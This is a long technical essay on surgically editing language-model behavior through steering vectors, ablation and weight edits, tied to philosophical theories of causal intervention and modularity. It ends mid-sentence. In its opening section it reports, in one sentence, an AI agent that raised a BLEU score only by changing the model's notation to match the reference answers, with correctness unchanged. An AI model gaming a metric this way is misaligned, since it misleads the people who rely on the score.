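# When Neural Network Internals Are Modular Enough for Surgical Behavior Edits

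## Changing one behavior from inside a network

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token by multiplying and adding many numbers. Some of these, the weights, are set in training and stay the same for every input. The others, the activations, are intermediate results that the network computes for each input. Anyone with access to a trained model's internals can change its behavior by directly altering its weights or activations. An edit is a deliberate change of this kind.

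An engineer may want a chatbot to stop padding its answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of edit on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on prompts that express a tendency to minimal answers and on prompts that suppress it, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model generated its replies. A second language model scored the replies on 67 behaviors, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. Between the strongest push away from minimal answers and the strongest push toward them, the score for giving concrete examples fell by 0.92, and the score for initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, fell by 0.90.

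How bad this is depends on what the engineer wanted. The scoring rubric defines a minimal answer as one that sticks to the question and initiative as going beyond it, so the loss of initiative is very nearly the edit doing its job. Examples are another matter. A student who asks what a metaphor is would probably like to see one, even in a short answer. (The figures cover the whole range of steering, in both directions. Going from no steering to full steering covers half of it, and since the response was close to a straight line, that step should account for roughly half the loss.)

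### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, and only a few of their parts matter for what follows. A transformer holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token of the text, and passes it through a stack of layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small mathematical model that Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, edited, the vector has 1,536 numbers and the stack has 28 layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalization step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do, a layer turns the stream $x$ into $x''$ in two moves:

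$$x' = x + \mathrm{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The attention block brings in information from other tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. It is made up of neurons, 8,960 per layer in the Qwen model, and neuron $i$ adds the vector $a_i(x)\,d_i$ to the stream. The vector $d_i$ is a column of weights that stays the same on every input unless someone edits it. The activation $a_i(x)$ is a single number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to this token in this context.

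*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory. Much of the trouble with edits comes from this sharing. Every later layer takes its input from the same running total, so a vector that an engineer adds at layer 10 becomes part of the input to layers 11 through 28, including any that serve behaviors the engineer did not want to change.

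After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities for the next token. Much of the experimental work on the insides of models measures behavior by the difference between two logits. Suppose the text so far is "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", and the tempting wrong one is "John". The measure is then

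$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that the logit difference between two names equals the model's log-odds of one over the other. At a logit difference of 0, the two names are equally probable, and at 3, "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives several reasons to prefer this measure to a count of right answers. It ignores any boost that a component gives to both names equally. It also detects edits that weaken the right answer without displacing it as the model's top choice. And because the final stream is a sum, each component's addition to the stream corresponds to an addition to the logit difference (again leaving normalization aside), so a researcher can calculate how much of a difference of 3 came from one particular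 head. The measure only works for behaviors that come down to a choice between tokens. Two logits can't show whether a response gives examples, which is why Ong and colleagues used a model as judge.

### Four kinds of edit

Ablation removes a component's contribution during the runs the experimenter chooses, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, and it affects only the patched run. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations on every input until the engineer turns it off. A weight edit changes the stored weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta$ and affects every later input until someone changes the weights again.

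An engineer can switch off a steering vector between requests, which restores the original model. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so everyone who runs the edited model gets it, and undoing it requires a copy of the old weights or of $\Delta$.

A weight edit can be more selective than a steering vector. Ong and colleagues added their vectors at every token of the prompt and the reply. If an engineer instead changes a single neuron's column $d_i$, the change is multiplied by $a_i(x)$ before it reaches the stream, so it has almost no effect where the neuron is nearly inactive. Koltcov and colleagues describe such an edit as a steering vector that switches on conditionally. But a weight edit can also act unconditionally. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports a small edit, found by gradient descent, whose four-column core amounts to a constant steering vector stored in the weights. The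 kind of edit therefore determines how long a change lasts and who can reverse it, but not how selective it is. This also applies to ablation, which becomes a weight edit when an engineer permanently sets the neuron's weights to zero.

### What makes an edit surgical

The target behavior is the behavior an edit is meant to change. The protected behaviors are the ones it is meant to leave as they were, and a collateral effect is an unwanted change that the edit causes in one of them. A surgical edit changes the target behavior by the wanted amount and keeps every protected behavior within a stated tolerance. In symbols, let $\Delta_0(e)$ be the change that edit $e$ causes in the target behavior and $\Delta_i(e)$ the change it causes in protected behavior $i$. With a wanted change $d$ and tolerances $\varepsilon_i$, the edit is surgical if

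$$\Delta_0(e) = d \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta_i(e)| \le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every protected behavior } i,$$

where the equality holds up to measurement error.

Calling an edit surgical requires saying which behaviors it should protect and how much each may change. If the engineer with the chatty model lists giving examples as a protected behavior and allows it to drift by a quarter of a point, the minimal-answers edit fails at full strength. If the engineer takes examples off the list, that failure disappears, even though the edited model is the same. The definition therefore misses changes in any behavior that no one thought to list. Any real test has the same weakness, because nobody can measure everything.

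The target needs as much care as the list. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small reasoning model, has a habit of repeating itself until it hits its length limit. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found that this happened on 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Takehi and colleagues had an AI agent repair the model by rewriting weights directly. The agent changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They also tested how well the model followed instructions, in effect a protected behavior, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that it improved. (An engineer who is happy with improvements can make the tolerance one-sided.)

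*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a replication in which Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did the editing. Its edits cut the share of MATH-500 answers that looped from 89.7% to between 1.4% and 7.1%. The share that ran to the length limit fell less, from 93.3% to 29–39%. The edits were therefore close to a complete success if the target was to end repetition, but only a partial success if it was to have the edited model finish its answers.

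Koltcov and colleagues asked an AI agent to raise a model's BLEU score on differential equations by changing a few weights. BLEU measures how much a written answer overlaps with a reference answer. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised the score by 24–32% on second-order equations, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same because the agent had changed the model's notation to match the references. The edit did not repair the model's mathematics, but it looks rather surgical if the goal was to change notation without affecting correctness.

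Some researchers define side effects inside the network. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures the unintended shift of activations toward directions other than the target, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests whether a weight edit changes a chosen set of internal features more than the rest. These measures take little compute and can be informative. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks, with accuracy tending to be lower when the measured damage was greater. But an activation shift that changes no protected behavior is not a collateral effect as defined above.

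### Why anyone would want one

One reason to change a single behavior is to correct a fact. When a company changes its chief executive, a model that learned the old name should give the new one and still name every other company's chief executive as before. A second reason is to remove a bad habit, such as the loops. A third is to test whether a component affects the network's output. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A researcher therefore has to change the component and see what happens to the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*,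 describe the usual procedure, which is to measure the output on a normal run, set the component to another value (zero, an average, or its value on a different input), and measure again. If the change disturbs other things that also affect the output, the researcher can't tell what caused the difference. Philosophers of causation therefore reserve the word "intervention" for a change that can affect the outcome only through the variable changed.

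The scientific purpose requires working inside the network. The other two have obvious alternatives that are sometimes good enough. Yang and colleagues reran the loop-ending edit and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.6% to 51.7%. When they instead left the weights alone and turned off the model's reasoning mode, an ordinary setting, accuracy rose to 48.6%, which is 93% of the edit's gain. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the setting recovered 82% of the gain.

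Prompting, the other easy option, also has side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to be concise and had one of them, Qwen3-8B, compare the replies with neutral ones. It judged the concise replies more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons. With Llama-3-8B, asking for both conciseness and expertise raised the rate for expertise from 28% to 71% but lowered the rate for conciseness from 81% to 48%, so the replies were no more concise than neutral ones. A prompt may also fail to produce the change at all, as in the experiment on differential equations, where a prompt did not achieve what the weight edit did.

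Retraining can remove the cause of a habit, but it is slow, and its effects also spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. It gave the reward only under that personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time staff found the cause, so they added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool. The instruction suppressed the habit but left it in the weights, and the post includes a command for users who want to delete the instruction and bring the goblins back.

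An edit to the weights might have removed it while sparing the rest of the model's figurative language, but such an edit may not have existed. If two behaviors depend on the same components in the same way, any change that affects one will affect the other. Or a good edit may have existed that no available method would have found. Even the 1.5-billion-weight model that Koltcov and colleagues used has 250,880 MLP neurons, and there are too many ways to alter a few of them together for an exhaustive search. The best case is a modular network, roughly one in which a single mechanism can change while the others keep working as before. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee modularity, because it rewards good output regardless of how easy the network is to edit. Which facts about a network's internal organization determine whether a surgical edit exists and whether anyone can find it?

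## Interventions and modularity in the theory of causation

Before language models existed, philosophers, economists and computer scientists trying to define causation had already asked whether someone can change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. On the interventionist view, X causes Y if a suitable change to X would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed the two best-known versions of this view, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have adopted much of its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), citing Woodward among others, counts support for intervention as a key virtue of a mechanistic explanation, because knowing which components produce a behavior helps to show how someone might change it. It is difficult to specify what makes a change suitable and what has to stay fixed while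 it happens.

### Structural equations and the do-operator

A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. Suppose three variables obey

$$X = 2Z, \qquad Y = Z + 3X,$$

and that Z, which comes from outside the system, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When Z is 1, X is 2 and Y is 7. When Z is 0, so are the others. Z affects Y by two routes, one direct and one through X. A transformer layer has the same shape: the incoming stream plays the part of Z, the attention block's output plays the part of X, and their sum continues up the stack.

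These structural equations run in one direction, from causes to effect. The equations $X = 2Z$ and $Z = X/2$ are algebraically equivalent, but as structural equations they conflict, because only the first implies that changing Z would change X.

Pearl's do-operator represents a change from outside. To work out the result of do(X = 0), one deletes the equation for X, writes X = 0 in its place, and keeps the other equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses how much this differs from observing that X is 0. Anyone who observes X = 0 in the example can infer that Z is 0, and so that Y is 0 as well. Anyone who sets X to 0 learns nothing about Z, and Y then equals Z, which is as likely to be 1 as 0:

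$$P(Y{=}0 \mid X{=}0) = 1, \qquad P(Y{=}0 \mid \mathrm{do}(X{=}0)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as the whole distribution of Y after an intervention sets X, which mixes X's contribution with Z's. Woodward prefers to define it as the difference in Y between two settings of X, with other circumstances held fixed. With Z held at 1, moving X from 0 to 2 raises Y from 1 to 7, so the effect is 6. Ablation experiments usually report a difference of this kind.

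The effects of two routes can also cancel. If the second equation were $Y = -6Z + 3X$, then Y would be 0 whatever Z was. Z would still be a direct cause of Y, because changing Z while holding X fixed would change Y. This is why the encyclopedia distinguishes a total cause from a direct cause. If an engineer changes one component and a behavior stays the same, the behavior may still depend on that component through routes whose effects cancel.

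### What counts as an intervention

The do-operator is silent about how anyone would bring the change about. Woodward treats the change as a variable in its own right, I, and defines it relative to a target X and an outcome Y. Evans and Shrapnel, in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, set out the four conditions from Woodward's 2003 book. In slightly plainer words, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y when:

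1. I causes X, or $I \to X$.
2. I cuts X off from its other causes, so that $X = g(I)$ whatever values those causes take.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X. Every causal path from I to Y has the form $I \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to Y$.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause C of Y that acts by a route avoiding X, or $I \perp C$.

Drug trials show why the third condition is needed. Patients who take a pill may recover because someone is looking after them, even if the drug does nothing. Giving the pill then affects recovery through a path that bypasses the drug, and philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed. The fourth condition prevents a different error. Atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, but the needle doesn't influence the weather. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand to match the actual pressure, it will still predict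 storms.

Zeroing a neuron meets all four conditions rather easily. The program fixes the neuron's value regardless of its inputs and writes to nothing else. If the experimenter compares two runs on the same prompt, every cause of the output off the neuron's path has the same value in both. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, since researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision. But perfect control over neurons doesn't guarantee the third condition when the target is the model's preference for short answers rather than one neuron's activation.

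### Modularity

The do-operator calculation that gave Y = 1 when Z is 1 and X is set to 0 relied on $Y = Z + 3X$ still holding after the equation for X was removed. This is the assumption of modularity, that each equation keeps holding when someone interferes with the others. Hausman and Woodward (1999) made it central to their account of causation in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. On their definition, as Evans and Shrapnel report it, an intervention on X does not change the functional relation between Y and the causes of Y that are not on the path from X to Y.

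Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write the assumption as a formula. Let $f_i$ be the mechanism that produces variable $x_i$ from its direct causes $\mathrm{Pa}_i$, and let $\tilde f_i$ be its replacement. Then

$$p_{\mathrm{do}(f_i \to \tilde f_i)}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \tilde p(x_i \mid \widetilde{\mathrm{Pa}}_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p(x_j \mid \mathrm{Pa}_j).$$

The product on the right contains one unchanged factor for each mechanism that the intervention did not alter. Setting a variable to a constant is the special case in which $\tilde f_i$ ignores its inputs. Lange and Kording warn that it is not always feasible to intervene on one mechanism without affecting others.

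A small change to the example shows what a failure looks like. Since X always equals 2Z, one can substitute it into the second equation and get

$$X = 2Z, \qquad Y = 7Z.$$

This pair fits every observation that the original pair fits. But if an intervention sets X to 0 while Z is 1, the new pair predicts that Y stays at 7, when in fact it falls to 1. The equation $Y = 7Z$ stops holding because the 7 is $1 + 3 \times 2$, and the 2 belongs to the mechanism that the intervention removed. (The encyclopedia makes the same substitution with letters for the coefficients.) So modularity is a property of a set of equations over chosen variables, and the same machine can have one description that is modular and another that isn't. Likewise, a simplified account of a neural network could predict its output on every prompt anyone tries and still give wrong predictions about edits.

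### Cartwright's toaster

Hausman and Woodward, along with Pearl and several economists, took modularity to be a general feature of causal systems. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright thought this plainly false of ordinary machines. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) describes a toaster in which heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. The current lets a solenoid pull back a catch, which releases a lever that pushes the toast rack open. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so no cause can move the rack alone.

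Cartwright traces the belief in modularity to the idea that each effect in a system should be able to take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. This could happen in two very different ways.

Replaceability is the possibility of replacing one mechanism alone. It means that there is another system with exactly the same laws, except that a new law fixes the value of the effect in question. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that such systems always exist, but she sets the matter aside.

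Or each effect could have a private cause, one that acts on it directly and on no other effect except by way of it. Cartwright writes out what this requires for a linear system:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}x_1 + u_2, \qquad \dots, \qquad x_n = \sum_{j<n} a_{nj}x_j + u_n.$$

The $u$'s are the private causes, which must vary independently of one another, and none may be fixed at zero. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient", since an experimenter can test whether one variable causes another by changing the first variable's $u$, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the second variable changes. The toaster is not such a system, because its rack obeys $x_{\text{rack}} = a\,x_{\text{lever}}$, with no $u$ term.

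Hausman's existing defence was that the lever may be the main cause of both the rack's movement and the break in the circuit, but never the complete cause of either. Each also depends on helping factors and on the absence of disturbances, and two effects are unlikely to share all of these. The bolts, for example, might count as a cause of the rack's movement alone. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this the toaster whose laws are in question. They explain why the lever moves the rack at all, and treating them as another cause inside the machine confuses the laws at work with the reason those laws hold. Disturbances are also unsuitable, because they often destroy the relation between cause and effect, while the theory requires something that adjusts the effect smoothly through its range.

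Cartwright also argues that if every causal system had private causes for all its effects, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused. Perhaps nobody can, but it would be strange if the definition of a cause settled the question.

This seems right as an argument against universal private causes, but it is much weaker against replaceability. A mechanic could remove the bolts and drive the rack with a separate motor, leaving the rest of the toaster as it was. The result would be a different toaster, but replaceability only requires a system with one law changed.

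### The replies

The published exchange soon moved to a related principle, the causal Markov condition, which holds that a variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. Hausman and Woodward had argued that anyone who thinks causes are a means of manipulating their effects must accept this condition. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, Cartwright (2002) disputed all three. Hausman and Woodward (2004) replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, granting that her comments exposed "gaps and difficulties" in their argument. They were not persuaded by some of her criticisms of the link between causation and manipulation. But they did not defend modularity for devices such as toasters, and confined themselves to rebuilding their argument and questioning her claim that the Markov condition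 typically fails when a cause produces by-products probabilistically.

The rebuilt argument also drew criticism. Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, argued in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) that its conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition and still doesn't follow. He attributed the problem to how Hausman and Woodward state modularity, in terms of independence between pairs of variables and interventions that cut a variable off from all its usual causes. A reformulation makes the argument valid, but Steel doubted that we learn much from the repaired version about why the Markov condition holds. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also called the proof invalid. She objected to its premise as well, which in her view concerns whether a relation that passes a certain test is causal and leaves open whether causes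 can be used to manipulate their effects.

An engineer editing a network can ignore most of this, because the Markov condition matters for inferring causes from statistics and the engineer already has the equations. Steel's objection about pairs is still relevant, because a similar gap arises when an edit has to protect several behaviors at once.

*Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (Pearl, 2007) answers the charge of non-modularity in a review of a later book by Cartwright, which uses a carburettor as an example instead of the toaster. The shape of a carburettor's chamber determines several causal relations at once, and Cartwright concluded that no one can change any of them alone, because changing one means redesigning the chamber. Pearl first replies that replacing an equation is an operation on symbols, which doesn't require the tools to make the change physically. No law can stop people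 smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and can sometimes estimate it from feasible experiments.

His second reply distinguishes changing an equation's parameters from overruling the equation. Two falling bodies obey

$$a_1 = g, \qquad a_2 = g.$$

Two falling bodies share the parameter $g$, and nobody can alter gravity for only one of them. But if someone catches one body, the hand supplies a second force that brings its acceleration to 0, while the other body keeps accelerating at $g$. Pearl suggests that a mechanic could similarly set the gas flow in the carburettor by installing a flow regulator, without changing the chamber's shape.

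The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two notions of intervention. A "setting" intervention puts a new value into the equations, while the more demanding notion requires that the intervention be possible in some sense that must be specified. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might well disturb the tides directly, so a surgical intervention may be physically impossible. Woodward thinks the causal claim still holds, because Newton's theory determines what would happen under such an intervention.

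Pearl and Woodward have the stronger argument about what causal claims mean. But someone who wants to change a machine still faces Cartwright's question of whether the intervention can actually be carried out, because a hypothetical one can't repair anything. Pearl's own regulator is an extra part that the original carburettor didn't have.

### A network as a set of structural equations

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network in exactly this form, with an input, two hidden layers and an output:

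$$H_1 = f_1(\text{input}), \qquad H_2 = f_2(H_1), \qquad Y = f_3(H_2).$$

The input is the only variable from outside. Everything else follows from it without chance, so for a fixed input and a fixed intervention the result is always the same. (When a chatbot gives varied answers to one question, the variation comes from a random choice among tokens after the network has computed their probabilities.)

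Replaceability holds here by construction. A program computes the functions one after another, and an engineer can overwrite $H_1$ between the first and second steps without changing any code or weights in $f_2$ and $f_3$. A computer can carry out Pearl's symbolic operation as an instruction, so interventions on units both make sense and are possible, and it no longer matters much which of the two the theory requires.

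Each of the four kinds of edit replaces a component's function with something different. Before the edit, the component outputs $f(x)$, where $x$ stands for its inputs.

| Edit | Output after the edit | Do the component's old causes still affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | a constant, such as 0 or the average | No |
| Activation patching | the value from another run | No |
| Steering | $f(x) + v$ | Yes |
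| Weight edit | $f$ with weights $W + \Delta$ | Yes, unless the new weights silence it |

Ablation and patching set a variable, which the literature calls a hard intervention, whereas a weight edit usually replaces a mechanism. In *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) explain why hard interventions are not enough with the example of raising a network's weights, which alters a mechanism without fixing any value. They define a soft intervention as one that replaces a variable's function with another, possibly non-constant one that depends on no additional causes. Steering also fits this definition, though it acts on activations. It fails Woodward's second condition because the steered component still responds to its usual inputs. The encyclopedia's example of such an intervention is an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income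 on top of what they already earn.

Setting and adding also combine differently. Geiger and colleagues prove that hard interventions on different variables give the same result in any order, and that a later hard intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one. Zeroing a neuron twice is therefore the same as zeroing it once, whereas adding a steering vector twice doubles the shift. Similarly, if two engineers each add a $\Delta$ to the same weights, the model carries both changes. Geiger and colleagues use the term "interventional" for instructions that, like these additions, transform the existing mechanism.

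Cartwright's carburettor example raises a problem for weight edits, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token of every text. If one equation describes a whole layer, an engineer can replace it and leave the other layers' equations alone. But if each token has its own equation, the equations share their weights, as the falling bodies share $g$, so a weight edit, like reshaping the carburettor's chamber, cannot change just one of them. An activation edit avoids this problem by overruling a single equation, as Pearl proposes. For example, an engineer can fix a neuron's value at the fifth token and let the same neuron respond normally at the sixth.

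### From separate units to separate behaviors

So much control over units makes it tempting to expect the same control over behaviors. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes:

1. An editor can set any unit to any value while every other function in the network stays as it was.
2. Every behavior depends entirely on the units, for a given input.
3. So an editor can change any behavior by setting some of the units.
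4. So an editor can change any behavior while every other behavior stays as it was.

The first two steps are true. The third follows, at least for behaviors that the network's output can express, because in the worst case the editor can overwrite the output scores. The fourth doesn't follow, because it replaces the unchanged functions of step 1 with unchanged behaviors, which are the values those functions produce. An unchanged function gives a different value when its input changes, just as the toaster's bolts stay as they were while the lever moves the rack. The unchanged functions therefore carry an edit forward into behaviors that the editor wanted to protect.

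Arithmetic makes the gap plain. Let two units $h_1$ and $h_2$ produce two behaviors:

$$B_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad B_2 = 2h_1 + 2h_2.$$

An editor can set either unit to any value without affecting the other. But $B_2$ is twice $B_1$ for every setting of the units, so nobody can change one behavior without changing the other. To reach step 4, the argument needs the extra premise that a surgical edit exists for each behavior, which is what it was meant to establish.

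When an edit intervenes too early in the network, the editor can sometimes fix the problem by overwriting the output instead, and only on prompts where the target behavior is at stake. This corresponds to Pearl's flow regulator, but it requires an added part that recognizes those prompts. If the recognizer sits elsewhere in the network or outside it, the edited component acquires a cause it didn't have before, which Massidda and colleagues rule out for soft interventions. The separation between the behaviors is then only as good as the recognizer. This method also doesn't help when both behaviors appear in the same answer. For example, a reply can't be both fully minimal and full of initiative as Ong and colleagues' rubric defines them, whatever recognizer or layer the editor chooses. The definitions themselves link these two behaviors, and the interventionist theory already requires variables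 to be distinct enough to vary separately before anyone intervenes on them.

What the editor needs, then, is close to Cartwright's private causes, with behaviors in the place of effects. The match isn't perfect. In the linear system above, $u_1$ acts directly on $x_1$ alone, but the change still reaches $x_2$ through the term $a_{21}x_1$. If $x_1$ is brevity and $x_2$ is the use of examples, a private handle on brevity will still cost examples wherever shorter answers leave less room for them. To raise $x_1$ by $d$ and hold $x_2$ still, the editor must move both private causes:

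$$\Delta u_1 = d, \qquad \Delta u_2 = -a_{21}\,d.$$

Protected behaviors that lie downstream of the target therefore need private causes of their own, as the target does. In other respects, the editor needs less than Cartwright's definition requires. The private causes don't have to be statistically independent, and if the wanted change is small, they don't have to change a behavior across its full range.

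Cartwright points out that scientists often manage without private causes. Suppose an experimenter can only change $x_1$ by a means that also affects the outcome along other routes. The measured effect, per unit of change in $x_1$, is then $c + A$, where $c$ is the effect of $x_1$ and $A$ is the contribution of the other routes. Anyone who knows $A$ can subtract it. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients given a medicine with a control group given a placebo, which should have the same psychological effect, instead of looking for a way to give the medicine without that effect. This method can work for a researcher who ablates a component to learn what it does, but not for an engineer repairing a model for users, because subtracting a collateral effect from a measurement doesn't remove it from the model. Knowing the size of the effect helps the engineer only if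 there is another way to offset it.

Checking behaviors two at a time can also mislead. Steel complained that a modularity condition about pairs was too weak to support Hausman and Woodward's conclusion, and edits have a gap of the same sort. Take

$$B_1 = h_1, \qquad B_2 = h_2, \qquad B_3 = h_1 + h_2.$$

An editor can change $B_1$ and protect $B_2$ by moving $h_1$ alone. The editor can also change $B_1$ and protect $B_3$ by raising $h_1$ and lowering $h_2$ by the same amount. Every pair of behaviors passes the test, but no edit changes $B_1$ while protecting both $B_2$ and $B_3$. Protecting several behaviors can therefore rule out an edit even when none of them individually conflicts with the target.

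None of this means that behaviors which share a unit must move together. Geiger and colleagues give an example with whole numbers. Suppose a single variable holds 352, one later process uses only the tens digit, and another uses only the units digit. Setting the variable to 0 disturbs both. But an edit can subtract the old tens digit and put in a new one,

$$352 - 5\cdot 10 + 7\cdot 10 = 372,$$

and the process that uses the units digit carries on as before. Geiger and colleagues show that edits of this sort behave exactly like hard interventions on a different set of variables, the digits. The two processes were separable all along, although the variable that held both numbers offered no sign of it, and an engineer who only tried ablation would have concluded that they were inseparable.

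## Interventions that change several causes at once

A fat-handed intervention on a variable X breaks Woodward's third condition, because it also affects the outcome Y by a route that avoids X. Scheines (2005), in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, whom later philosophers cite for the term, distinguished two forms:

$$X \leftarrow I \rightarrow Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad X \leftarrow I \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y.$$

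In the form on the left, the manipulation I acts directly on the outcome, Y, so X and Y change together even if X has no effect on Y. Scheines calls this fatal to causal inference. In the form on the right, the extra route passes through a third variable, Z. A researcher who can measure Z can still find out whether X affects Y by comparing only cases with the same value of Z.

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, describe fat-handed interventions as ones that imply correlated interventions on two variables. They had to exclude these to prove their theorems about how many experiments it takes to discover a causal structure. Under their assumptions, for example, five experiments are enough for 16 variables if the experimenter can set several variables independently in the same experiment. If setting one variable also moves another, the guarantee doesn't hold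 in general.

An edit can change more than the engineer meant for several quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

### Accidental leaks

Suppose two trials reduce obesity by the same amount, one through exercise and the other through diet. Hernán and Taubman argued that mortality would be lower in the exercise trial because exercise and diet have different effects besides weight loss. They concluded that research meant to inform policy might do better to study lifestyles than obesity. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, replies that these other effects may explain the entire difference between the trials, in which case obesity could still have a definite effect on mortality. A researcher with separate data on the other effects of exercise could subtract them from the trial's result.

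Steering vectors can cause unintended changes in the same way. If an engineer computes a vector for brevity from pairs of prompts in which the shorter prompt is also less polite, the vector will contain both differences, and adding it will make the model ruder as well as briefer. Better-matched prompts would prevent this, because the rudeness comes from the choice of prompts and not from brevity itself.

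### A whole and its parts

Other manipulations are fat-handed however careful the experimenter is. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the example of the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. The folding consists of events in certain cells, which release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. Could anyone intervene on the folding and affect the cells only by way of the folding? Their proof that nobody could runs roughly as follows:

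1. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes.
2. So whatever changes the folding also makes a difference to the cells, and on an interventionist theory it is therefore a cause of what happens in them.
3. The folding and the cellular events don't cause each other, because they overlap in space and time.
4. So the manipulation reaches the cells by a route that avoids the folding, which makes it fat-handed.

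The argument doesn't work in the other direction, since a change in one cell may leave the folding as it was.

Baumgartner and Gebharter were criticizing the philosopher Carl Craver, who had proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if ideal interventions on the whole change the part and ideal interventions on the part change the whole. If no such interventions on wholes exist, his proposal implies that no mechanism has any parts. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, had already noticed the tension and suggested that experiments across levels are fat-handed interventions, which can explain the relation between levels without causation between them. Woodward amended his definition to allow routes that pass through whatever the target consists of.

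Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, object that this amendment does not help a scientist find the parts, because the scientist must already know what the whole consists of to tell whether an experiment qualifies for the exemption. They propose testing instead whether an intervention on a part is horizontally surgical with respect to the whole. It is if it causes a change in the part, any change it causes in the whole happens at the same time, and it directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole.

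Their example is an amplifier with two transistors, whose overall gain is the sum of the two individual gains. Turning down the first transistor lowers its own gain and the overall gain at the same moment. It acts directly on no other part, so the intervention is horizontally surgical. Smashing the first transistor and a disconnected heat sink with a hammer also lowers the overall gain, but it acts directly on two parts, so we shouldn't conclude that the heat sink amplifies anything. They prove that any part that passes this test helps make up the whole. If it didn't, some other part on the same level would have had to change at the same moment to account for the change in the whole. Since simultaneous changes can't cause each other, the intervention would have acted directly on both parts and failed the test.

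Craver and colleagues have since replaced the original proposal with one that treats a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and looks for the parts that lie causally between the two. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this reduces the relation between whole and part to ordinary causation, and that the new criterion can't show that a part is irrelevant. These are fair objections to a theory of constitution, but the new proposal is close to what researchers do with a language model, where a prompt goes in, text comes out, and the components under study lie in between.

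Networks also contain wholes in the stricter sense. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly the residual stream $h$ points along some direction $w$:

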